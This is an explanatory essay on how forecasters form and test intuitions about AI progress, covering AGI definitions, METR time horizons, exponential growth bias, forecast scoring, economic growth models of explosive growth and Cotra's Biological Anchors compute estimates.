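# How forecasters' intuitions about AI progress form and change with experience

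## What an intuition about AI progress is and how it can be tested

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will be able to do particular things and how fast the change will come. They rely partly on measurements, such as computing power, test scores and revenue. But no measurement can show whether a trend will hold for another ten years, or whether a machine that passes an exam can also do the job the exam is for. On those questions, forecasters rely on their sense of what is plausible.

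That sense is an intuition, or gut feeling, which is a judgment of how likely or how near something is, made without explicit calculation. People often express it as a number. A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, such as 20% that AI will write most new software by 2030. An update is a change in a credence or forecast, whether from new evidence, reflection or hearing what other people think. Probability theory limits how far people can predict their own updates. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated level. Forecasters usually quote only the median, the year by which they think AI has an even chance of reaching that level. Two people with the same median can still disagree a good deal about the chance that AI gets there by next year.

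Some forecasters base their intuitions about AI progress on models of economic growth, which give them a sense of how fast a world economy can change. Others reason by analogy, most often with the human brain, and ask how much computing power it would take to match one. People also form intuitions by giving an AI system their own work and noticing what it can do.

### What the forecasts are about

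Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people can. This loose definition starts to matter when someone predicts the year AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote on the panel's AGI timelines instead refers to the first year in which a commercial system outperforms top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical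 work tasks.

A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. If it beat nine out of ten professionals in every office job, but never the best one, it would pass the 90th-percentile test and fail the footnote's. A system that beat everybody at most tasks but could not do a trial lawyer's work would pass only the footnote's test. So a year given for one definition sets neither an earliest nor a latest year for the other.

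How the question is framed also affects the forecast date. The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates rest on that assumption, the year by which experts give AGI an even chance overall is later than 2050. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), which a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts at about 2057. A headline could honestly use either year, although the 2057 estimate is rough because it combines medians of separate answers.

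Forecasters who want predictions they can check sooner forecast measured quantities. The most watched is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A time horizon of eight hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. It does not mean the model runs for eight hours, or that it could do a full day's work in an ordinary job.

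In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Wiblin (2026) lists several cautions. The tasks are cleanly specified problems in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, probably the work that AI does best. The people METR times are new to the code, and someone who knew it well might in some cases need a tenth of the time. Success also varies between tasks of the same length. By METR's rule of thumb, at the length where a model succeeds half the time, it always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. By July 2026 the best models had reached the top of the scale, because METR had not been able to build standard tasks long enough to test their limits.

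The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a broader measure. It combines results on about 40 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, into a single score for each model. Because the index combines so many benchmarks, a point on it doesn't correspond to any particular task. A forecaster could predict next year's ECI scores exactly and still not know which office tasks the models will be able to do.

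### When an intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when a professional's intuition is worth trusting. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions without comparing options. The two had expected to disagree, but they found that they agreed most of the time.

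Both accepted the psychologist Herbert Simon's account, in which skilled intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation calls up something from memory that supplies the answer. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect infants with a developing infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases drew out a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

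If intuition is recognition, it can be reliable only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Feeling certain does not make up for the lack of either condition. As an assessor in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as convinced.

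Forecasting next year's benchmark score partly meets these conditions, because past scores are on record and the answer arrives soon, with little room for dispute. For example, in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the best 80% time horizon (the stricter version, at which a model succeeds four times in five) would be by the end of the year. It was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Such feedback is excellent, but a forecaster gets only a few results like this a year, far fewer than the number of infants a nurse sees, and the tests keep going out of date.

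The date of AGI is very poorly suited to skilled intuition, because there are no earlier cases and feedback comes only once, too late to learn from. Kahneman and Klein place long-term political forecasts and forecasts of individual stock prices in what they call a zero-validity environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. AI may be somewhat more regular than politics, since it depends partly on computing power, whose growth people can measure. But nobody has had the practice needed to become skilled at using that regularity to predict when AGI will arrive.

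Daily use of AI systems gives feedback within minutes, but the feedback is about whether a current model can do a particular task, not about how fast AI will progress. Kahneman and Klein describe how readily people answer an easy question in place of a hard one. For example, when people are told that Julie read fluently at age four and are asked for her grade average on graduating, most think of a grade as impressive as her early reading, although the two are not highly correlated. Someone who has just watched a model finish a week's work in an afternoon could make the same mistake by judging how soon AI will do everything from how impressed they are.

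An AI researcher who has run hundreds of experiments may have superb instincts about which one will work next but still have unreliable intuitions about AI progress more broadly. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill in some of a professional's tasks but not others, and they note that professionals find it hard to tell where their own skill stops.

Where cues are weak, a simple formula often outperforms an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas did better than human judges in 63, worse in 8 and about equally well in 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from their consistency. For AI, the obvious formula is to measure a rate of change and extrapolate it. But a formula needs a body of similar cases and conditions stable enough to keep it from becoming obsolete, and AI progress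 may not provide either.

### Why steady doubling feels slower than it is

People can easily extend an exponential trend on paper, but their intuitive estimates are usually too low. In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed psychology students at Pennsylvania State University a pollution index for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked the students to predict intuitively what the index would be five years later. Each value is roughly 2.7 times the one before, and at that rate the answer is about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half of the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

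The 1977 follow-up *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, summarised the error in a formula. If the true series is e^(bx), people continue it as (αe^(βb))^x, where β is the share of the growth exponent they take into account and α is a multiplier that varies from person to person. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would expect the pollution index, which actually grows by 172% a year, to grow by 22% a year and reach about 400 after five more years.

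*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) describes the bias as a tendency to "linearize exponential functions" and finds that households with more of it borrow more and save less. If a quantity grows from 1 to 2 in four months, someone who extends this in a straight line adds 1 every four months and predicts 7 after two years. If the quantity keeps doubling every four months, it doubles six times in two years and reaches 2⁶ = 64.

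Four months is also the recent doubling time of METR's time horizon, according to Wiblin, down from seven months before mid-2024. A seven-month doubling time would turn 1 into about 11 over the same two years, so getting the rate wrong can produce nearly as large an error as getting the shape wrong. The expert panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, from a start of 1.5 in late April, implies a doubling time of about seven months. Doubling every four months would have meant more than six hours. The experts' intuition may have underestimated the growth, but they may equally have relied on the older trend or expected a slowdown, and we can't tell which from the forecast alone.

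The wording of a question about growth can greatly affect how accurately people answer it. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 students at Swiss universities a scenario in which 974 people have an infection and the number grows by 26% a day. When asked how many people would have it after 30 days, 90% of the students guessed too low. The median guess was 15,000, and the right answer is about a million. Other students were told, equivalently, that the number doubles every three days, and their median guess was 256,000. When students were instead asked how long it would take to reach a million, the median answer was correct. This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasting, where people often talk in doubling times and ask for dates.

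Other remedies look weaker. Students who knew about the bias still drastically underestimated the growth. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* found that a longer run of data doesn't help either. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) found that participants in an experiment that paid for accuracy strongly overestimated how accurate their estimates were.

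These experiments don't show that the steepest forecast is the best one, because the experimenter decides that the growth continues. Many things that grow exponentially for a while level off later, so a habit of predicting less growth than the trend implies may be quite sensible. Wiblin gives a good example of the opposite mistake, which is to extend a trend naively. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its early 2026 rate, it would equal the world's current GDP in early 2028. The psychology explains why a correct extrapolation can feel absurd, but not whether the trend will last.

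### How to score a forecast

Because someone who gives an event a 20% chance is not simply wrong if it happens, forecasters score probabilities, most often with a rule the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Because the error is squared, forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe.

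Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and another gives it 20%. The table shows each forecaster's penalty on a single question and in total over twenty questions, if each repeats the same forecast every time.

| Outcome | Forecaster who says 5% | Forecaster who says 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| The event does not happen | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Twenty questions, one event happens | 0.95 | 1.40 |
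| Twenty questions, four events happen | 3.65 | 3.20 |

Suppose one forecaster gives each of twenty events a 5% chance and another gives each a 20% chance. If one event happens, the 5% forecaster was more accurate overall, and if four happen, the 20% forecaster was. A single event can't distinguish these cases, because events that deserve 5% still happen one time in twenty, even though the 5% forecaster looks foolish when they do. One dramatic AI release therefore proves little about who had the better judgment beforehand.

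Twenty questions are a real test of a forecaster only if they are independent, and questions about AI seldom are. Suppose all twenty are about coding benchmarks in the same year, and a new training method raises the scores on all of them. The forecaster's results on all twenty would then depend on a single guess about that method. By a standard formula, if the forecaster's scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, n questions provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones.

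## Economic growth models and the opposite expectations they produce

Forecasters of economic growth have even fewer independent cases to draw on, because the world economy has only one history. Even so, many forecasters rely on that history for their sense of how much AI could change the world and how quickly. Gross world product (GWP), the global equivalent of a country's gross domestic product (GDP), is the value of everything the world produces in a year. It has grown by about 3% a year since 1900.

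People who study the history of economic growth can reach opposite expectations depending on how far back they look. Davidson (2021) compares the two views in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. In the richest countries, income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and people who start from that record expect similar growth for the rest of this century. Over the last 10,000 years, however, growth has sped up. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, and only a few hundred more to reach 3%. People who start from this longer record may expect another tenfold rise, to 30% a year, which is Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth". At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years.

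### How people and ideas speed each other up

The economist Michael Kremer gave an influential explanation of the long acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using estimates of world population going back a million years. In a society close to subsistence, a better way of growing wheat means more food and therefore more people, who come up with more ideas. Davidson's summary of his research, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates this by supposing that every 100 new ideas let the population double. A small population might take 3,000 years to have the first 100 ideas. The larger population might then need 1,000 years for the next 100, and an even larger one only 300.

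Kremer also compared five regions that had developed in isolation from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 CE matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which would happen by chance 1 time in 120. But the regions with the most people also had the most land and the widest choice of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not fully explain the differences in technology.

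Ideas can speed up growth in this way because any number of people can use the same one. Two factories can share a design, for example, though each needs its own machines. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) describes an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital (such as buildings and machines), skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Doubling the labour, capital and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. If technology doubles too, each copy produces twice as much, and output quadruples. The economy can then reinvest four times as much as before, so in the next generation it triples all its inputs, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

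### Why accelerating growth leads to infinity

A short equation captures this kind of growth. If Y is output and t is time in years, then

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where a is a constant and b measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = aY^b. When b is 0, the growth rate is always a, which is ordinary exponential growth. When b is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

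To see where this leads when b is above 0, put everything involving Y on one side, which gives Y^(−1−b) dY = a dt, and integrate from a starting output of Y₀:

Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

The right-hand side falls steadily as time passes and reaches zero when t = Y₀^(−b) / (ab). But Y^(−b) is 1 divided by a power of Y, so it can only reach zero if Y becomes infinite. Since the growth rate at the start is g₀ = aY₀^b, the time until output becomes infinite is

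T = 1 / (b × g₀)

At 2% growth, that is 50 years if b is 1 and 100 years if b is 0.5. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The table compares it with exponential growth from the same starting rate.

| Starting from 2% growth a year | b = 0 (exponential) | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for the first doubling | 35 | 29 | 25 |
| Years for the second doubling | 35 | 21 | 12.5 |
| Years for the third doubling | 35 | 15 | 6 |
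| Years until growth reaches 30% | never | 93 | 47 |
| Years until output is infinite | never | 100 | 50 |

Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took (half when b is 1, about 71% when b is 0.5), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

Real output can't become infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point. But growth in the equation passes 30% a few years before output becomes infinite, so a sceptic about explosive growth has to argue that the equation fails before growth gets that high.

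This pattern has failed early before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population since the birth of Jesus and announced, evidently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that a simple hyperbola (b = 1) accounts for 99.9% of the variation in world population between the years 1 and 1973. The same paper fits world GDP with a curve where b = 0.5. The percentage of variation explained depends mostly on the largest and most recent values, so it is weak evidence about ancient times, and it gave no sign that the pattern was about to end.

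### Roodman's model and the year 2047

Roodman's model is the most careful attempt to extend the curve into the future. He used estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The earliest is $1.6 billion, or 4 million people times $400, the estimated income each needed to survive. The latest is $73.6 trillion. He added random shocks to the equation to represent events such as plagues, wars and financial crises, then fitted the model to the data and simulated 10,000 possible histories. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

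Roodman then calculated when output would become infinite if the model continued to hold after 2019. The median year was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that it would never happen was 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability holds only if the equation has the right form, and he does not offer it as his own view of the future.

The 2047 date also depends on how we interpret recent growth. Roodman's figures for the fitted curve without shocks imply that b is about 0.56. With that value, the formula above gives 2047 only if output was growing about 6.4% a year in 2019. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year, and using that rate moves the date to about 2067. Someone who sees the shortfall as a temporary dip below the trend would keep the earlier date, while someone who starts from the actual growth rate would add 20 years.

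Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given date and comparing its projections with what happened next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the projections from 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The four values since 1990 were all low relative to the projections. A forecaster who trusted the model would have expected too little growth in the nineteenth century and too much in recent decades.

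Roodman's new version of the technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), still finds a median year of 2047. He presents this as an "outside view", the psychologists' term for a forecast based on how often similar things happened before. An "inside view" uses the details of the case, and here it points to growth of 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will have less catching up to do. The two views conflict, but an outside view normally draws on many similar cases, and this one has only a single world economy.

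Roodman interprets the infinity in the model's projection as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shrink as well as grow. When he added natural resources to a simpler version of the model, rapid growth used them up and output collapsed.

### Why the acceleration stopped and how AI might restart it

If feedback between people and ideas caused the acceleration, we need to explain why growth in rich countries has been steady for so long. Davidson's answer is that from about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose. New ideas still raised output, but the extra output made people richer instead of more numerous, so the number of people having ideas didn't grow to match.

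Growth didn't stop, because population and the number of researchers continued to rise for other reasons. Each new idea takes more effort to find than the last. In the models Davidson favours, a steadily growing number of researchers is just enough to keep income growing at a constant rate. Those models imply that growth will slow this century as population growth slows. Davidson gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will double only about every 50 years.

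AI could restore the feedback if it can do the work of people, including research. Higher output could then pay for more computers to run more AI workers, which would produce more ideas for improving computers and software and raising output further. Families may choose not to have more children, and a child takes about twenty years to become a worker, but a company can run another copy of an AI system as soon as it has the hardware.

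Models built to explain growth since 1900 often lead to a similar result. In those models, adding machines has less and less effect when the number of workers is fixed. In Davidson's example, the first billion laptops make people more productive, but after ten billion, another billion hardly help because there is nobody to use them. If AI systems can use the laptops, this limit disappears.

Both arguments require AI that can replace people very widely, including in cutting-edge science, new businesses and factories. Davidson estimates a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives early enough for growth to reach 30% by 2100, and a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would then follow. Multiplying the two gives his overall figure of at least 10%.

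The research also made him less confident that steady growth is the normal state of an economy. In most models meant to explain technological progress, growth is constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value. If that parameter is slightly higher or lower, growth either accelerates without limit or dies away. He therefore considers both explosive growth and a long slowdown plausible.

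### How far to trust the ancient figures

The case for acceleration relies on estimates of population and income thousands of years ago, when nobody measured either. Roodman quotes the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures are widely used, on their method: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates of early output are mostly the population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income, so they don't provide a separate check.

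Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that this evidence is too weak to establish a smooth acceleration over thousands of years. Growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that could have been a single change. Davidson accepts this possibility, noting that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE and that the rise between 1500 and 1900 could be one slow step.

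Part of Garfinkel's criticism concerned Kremer's version of the theory, in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so that b is 1. A commenter replied that the value of b hardly matters for the question in the title, since any b above 0 still leads to infinity, and estimated b at about 0.55 for output since 10,000 BCE. The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't make the ancient data more reliable, and any estimate of b that relies on them has the same weakness. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took a middle position in *A note on historical economic growth*. His best guess was that the data fit the accelerating pattern reasonably well, though ambiguously, and he was far from confident.

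Even if growth sped up in steps in the past, another step could follow. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) had already described growth this way. According to Roodman, Hanson was the first to study output rather than population over such a long period, mainly using estimates by the economist Brad De Long. Hanson found that the series fitted three modes of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. If another mode followed the same pattern, the world economy would double in days.

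For a forecaster, a curve and a step differ mostly in how much warning they give. On a smooth curve, growth would rise from 3% to 4% and then 6%, and people could watch it happen. Before a step, people would learn almost nothing about what was coming from years of ordinary growth.

### Why a few slow tasks can hold growth back

Many economists expect much less from AI. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher and longtime AI forecaster, describes their reasoning in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*. Electricity, radio, computers and the internet all arrived in the last 150 years, but none raised growth in the leading economies much above 2%. On this view, growth would have slowed without new technology, and AI is the next invention that will keep it going.

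Daron Acemoglu quantified the sceptical case in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by adding up the savings from individual tasks. He estimated that AI could affect roughly 20% of work tasks by value, that about 23% of those could be profitably automated within ten years, and that automating them would cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the three gives a gain of about 0.66% over the decade in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

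The method is transparent, so anyone who disagrees with the estimate can change an input. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also started from estimates of which tasks AI can do, but got between 0.5 and 1.3 points a year using different assumptions about adoption and about how many tasks would be profitable to automate. However, the inputs describe AI systems available at the time or expected soon, so Acemoglu's estimate would not apply if AI could do nearly all work.

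Most products need many kinds of work, which is a more general reason to expect modest growth. Suppose something takes 100 hours to make, and AI can do 50 of those hours of work instantly. Each item now takes half as long, so output at most doubles, and only if everyone who did the automated half can immediately move to the other half. If AI made the automated work only ten times faster, the total would fall to 55 hours and output would rise by 82%. A further tenfold speedup would bring the total to 50.5 hours and raise output by another 9%.

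The economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". William Baumol had earlier described how the same problem affects prices, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in jobs where productivity has risen, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. As technology makes some things cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever it hasn't improved, and further progress in the cheap things matters less. In the example above, the automated half's share of the hours falls from 50% to 9% after the first tenfold speed-up.

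If a share s of the necessary work becomes instantaneous, output can rise by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − s). The limit is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does 90% and 100 when it does 99%. For this process alone to produce growth of 30% a year, the share of work left to people would have to shrink by 23% every year, to about 7% after ten years.

The weak-link argument is strong against predictions of explosive growth from AI that does half or even most of all work, but it weakens as the share left to people approaches zero. Davidson agrees that people could become the bottleneck if research or production still needed them. The main question is whether some essential tasks will stay with people for decades. That could happen even if AI were able to do those tasks, because governments could forbid uncertified systems from doing certain work, as Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*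 points out.

### What people expect if AI becomes very capable

Most of these arguments come from a small number of specialists. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked a wider group for numerical estimates. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. The researchers had contacted 4,866 experts, so the 121 economists and AI experts in the final sample are a small and possibly unusual group.

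Participants first gave probabilities for three scenarios describing what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
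- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can cut years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave a 39% probability to the slow scenario, 47% to the moderate one and 14% to the rapid one. Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress, giving 45% to the slow scenario and 13% to the rapid one.

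Participants then forecast average US GDP growth over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Group | To 2030, overall | To 2030, rapid AI | To 2050, overall | To 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
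| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth of 3.5% rather than 2.5% would, on the economists' forecasts, make the US economy about 25% larger by 2050. But the median economist still expects machines that outperform people at most tasks to bring slower growth than the post-war boom, when growth averaged 4.06% between 1951 and 1973. No group's median forecast is anywhere near 30%.

Economists' most common explanation was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. These are sensible reasons to expect a delay before 2030, but they are less convincing for 2050, twenty years after the abilities exist in the scenario.

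The survey may also have influenced the answers by prominently displaying historical data, which Karger and colleagues suggest participants may have relied on too much. Davidson raised a similar concern about an earlier survey, in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Those experts saw growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about the longer-run acceleration in growth. We don't know whether seeing data from 10,000 BCE onward would have changed either group's forecasts.

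### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

People can disagree about growth because they expect different AI systems or because they expect different effects from the same systems. The growth models differ largely in their assumptions about AI ability. Karger and colleagues note that Acemoglu and the theorists who find explosive growth partly agree about how automation works but assume very different levels of AI ability. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters also disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

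Karger and colleagues found the opposite among their economists. Different views about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3% of the total variation in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030, and different views about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%. Nearly all the rest was each person's own uncertainty.

The quartiles of the economists' answers help explain why the first figure is so small. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability below about 7%, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. But they typically expected it to add only about one percentage point to growth compared with the other scenarios, so moving from 7% to 20% changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. The same move would change it by nearly four points for someone who thinks the rapid scenario would bring 30% growth. Disagreement about AI's abilities has little effect on these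 forecasts because most of the economists think those abilities have little effect on growth. Cunningham could still be right about people who expect explosive growth.

The scenarios also leave room for hidden disagreement. If two participants accept the rapid scenario, one could be imagining AI that barely meets the description and the other AI that goes far beyond it, and the analysis would treat this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect was small, because participants' written explanations suggested that they understood the scenarios in similar ways.

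Another of their results suggests that forecasters can change their minds about AI without changing their minds about growth. In February 2026, a separate, larger expert panel gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than these participants had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

### What a growth model can tell us about dates

We can't infer from any of this when AI will reach a given level. Roodman's model uses only the size of the world economy, so its median year of 2047 would be the same if output had followed the same path without computers. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Karger and colleagues cite, gave the same median year for AI that outperforms people at all tasks. The two dates don't confirm each other, because the model extends a curve through past output, while the researchers were judging what machines will be able to do.

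Other growth models can estimate what happens to output if AI replaces most workers in 2035, but they take that date as an input. It has to come from another source, such as the trends in computing power that Davidson used in a later model.

A growth forecast can rule out an arrival date for AI only if the AI is defined partly by its economic effect. Davidson began his research partly to check whether economics gave strong reasons to reject predictions of "transformative AI", which Cotra had defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. If growth stayed near 3% until 2100, AI of that kind could not have arrived by then, but AI that can do every job might have, if laws or shortages kept it out of most workplaces. Someone can also expect ordinary growth and have an extreme view of AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky,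 who believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, as expecting that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

Cotra's own expectation combines a date with a growth model. In the 80,000 Hours interview, published in February 2026, she said there was "a pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers, which she described as 10,000 years of progress instead of 25. She expects that in the early 2030s AI will beat the best human experts at any remote computer task, and thinks it could be running factories and repairing machines without human labour within another year or two.

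Her remark is about how different the world will look, which can be expressed as growth in more than one way. In Roodman's data, output rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019. Repeating that in the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would take growth of about 56% a year. But most of the increase came from population growth. Income per person rose only about 24-fold, and repeating that rise by 2050 would take about 14% a year. If the fast growth began only in 2033, income per person would have to grow about 21% a year to reach the same level by 2050, or about 37% a year if it began in 2040.

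## The comparison with the brain: Cotra's Biological Anchors report

Growth models need the arrival date of capable AI as an input. In the early 2020s, many forecasters took that date from a comparison with the human brain. Ajeya Cotra developed the comparison at Open Philanthropy in a long draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Biological Anchors. Cotra asked when an AI developer would be able to afford enough computing power to train a "transformative model", meaning a single AI model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

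Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and then how fast the amount developers could afford would grow. She measured computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

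### Six ways to count the computation in a brain

Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, so the computation that produced it might be a rough guide to what a machine would need. But people can count that computation in several ways, with very different results.

The lowest estimate is based on one human lifetime. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. That was only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra thought it was far too low, because AI models need much more practice than people do. GPT-3, for example, trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. She raised the central estimate by a factor of 1,000, which she chose "somewhat arbitrarily".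 She also cut the probability of the lowest amounts, reasoning that if companies could afford enough computation to train a transformative model, one of them probably would have done so already.

The highest estimate covers all of evolution since the first animals with neurons. Most animals in that history were tiny, so Cotra used the nematode, a small worm, as the average ancestor. If 10²¹ animals each perform 10⁴ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

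Cotra gave most weight to a different calculation, which asks how much computation it would take to train an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain. Her formula was

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does in each "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the brain's rate, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than natural ones. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. She estimated from existing networks that a model has roughly one parameter for every 30 FLOP, so P is about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples. In one worked example Cotra used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, which give about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples for this P.

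H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. H might be the time it takes to read a word if the task is writing grammatical English. It might be months or years if the task is learning a new job as quickly as a person can, because natural selection shaped that ability over whole generations. With an H of about nine hours, the formula gives 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median for medium horizons, which combines a range of values for each input, is lower, at about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

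She also considered a version in which the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The table shows the median for each anchor and the probability she gave that anchor.

| Anchor | Median FLOP needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
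| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
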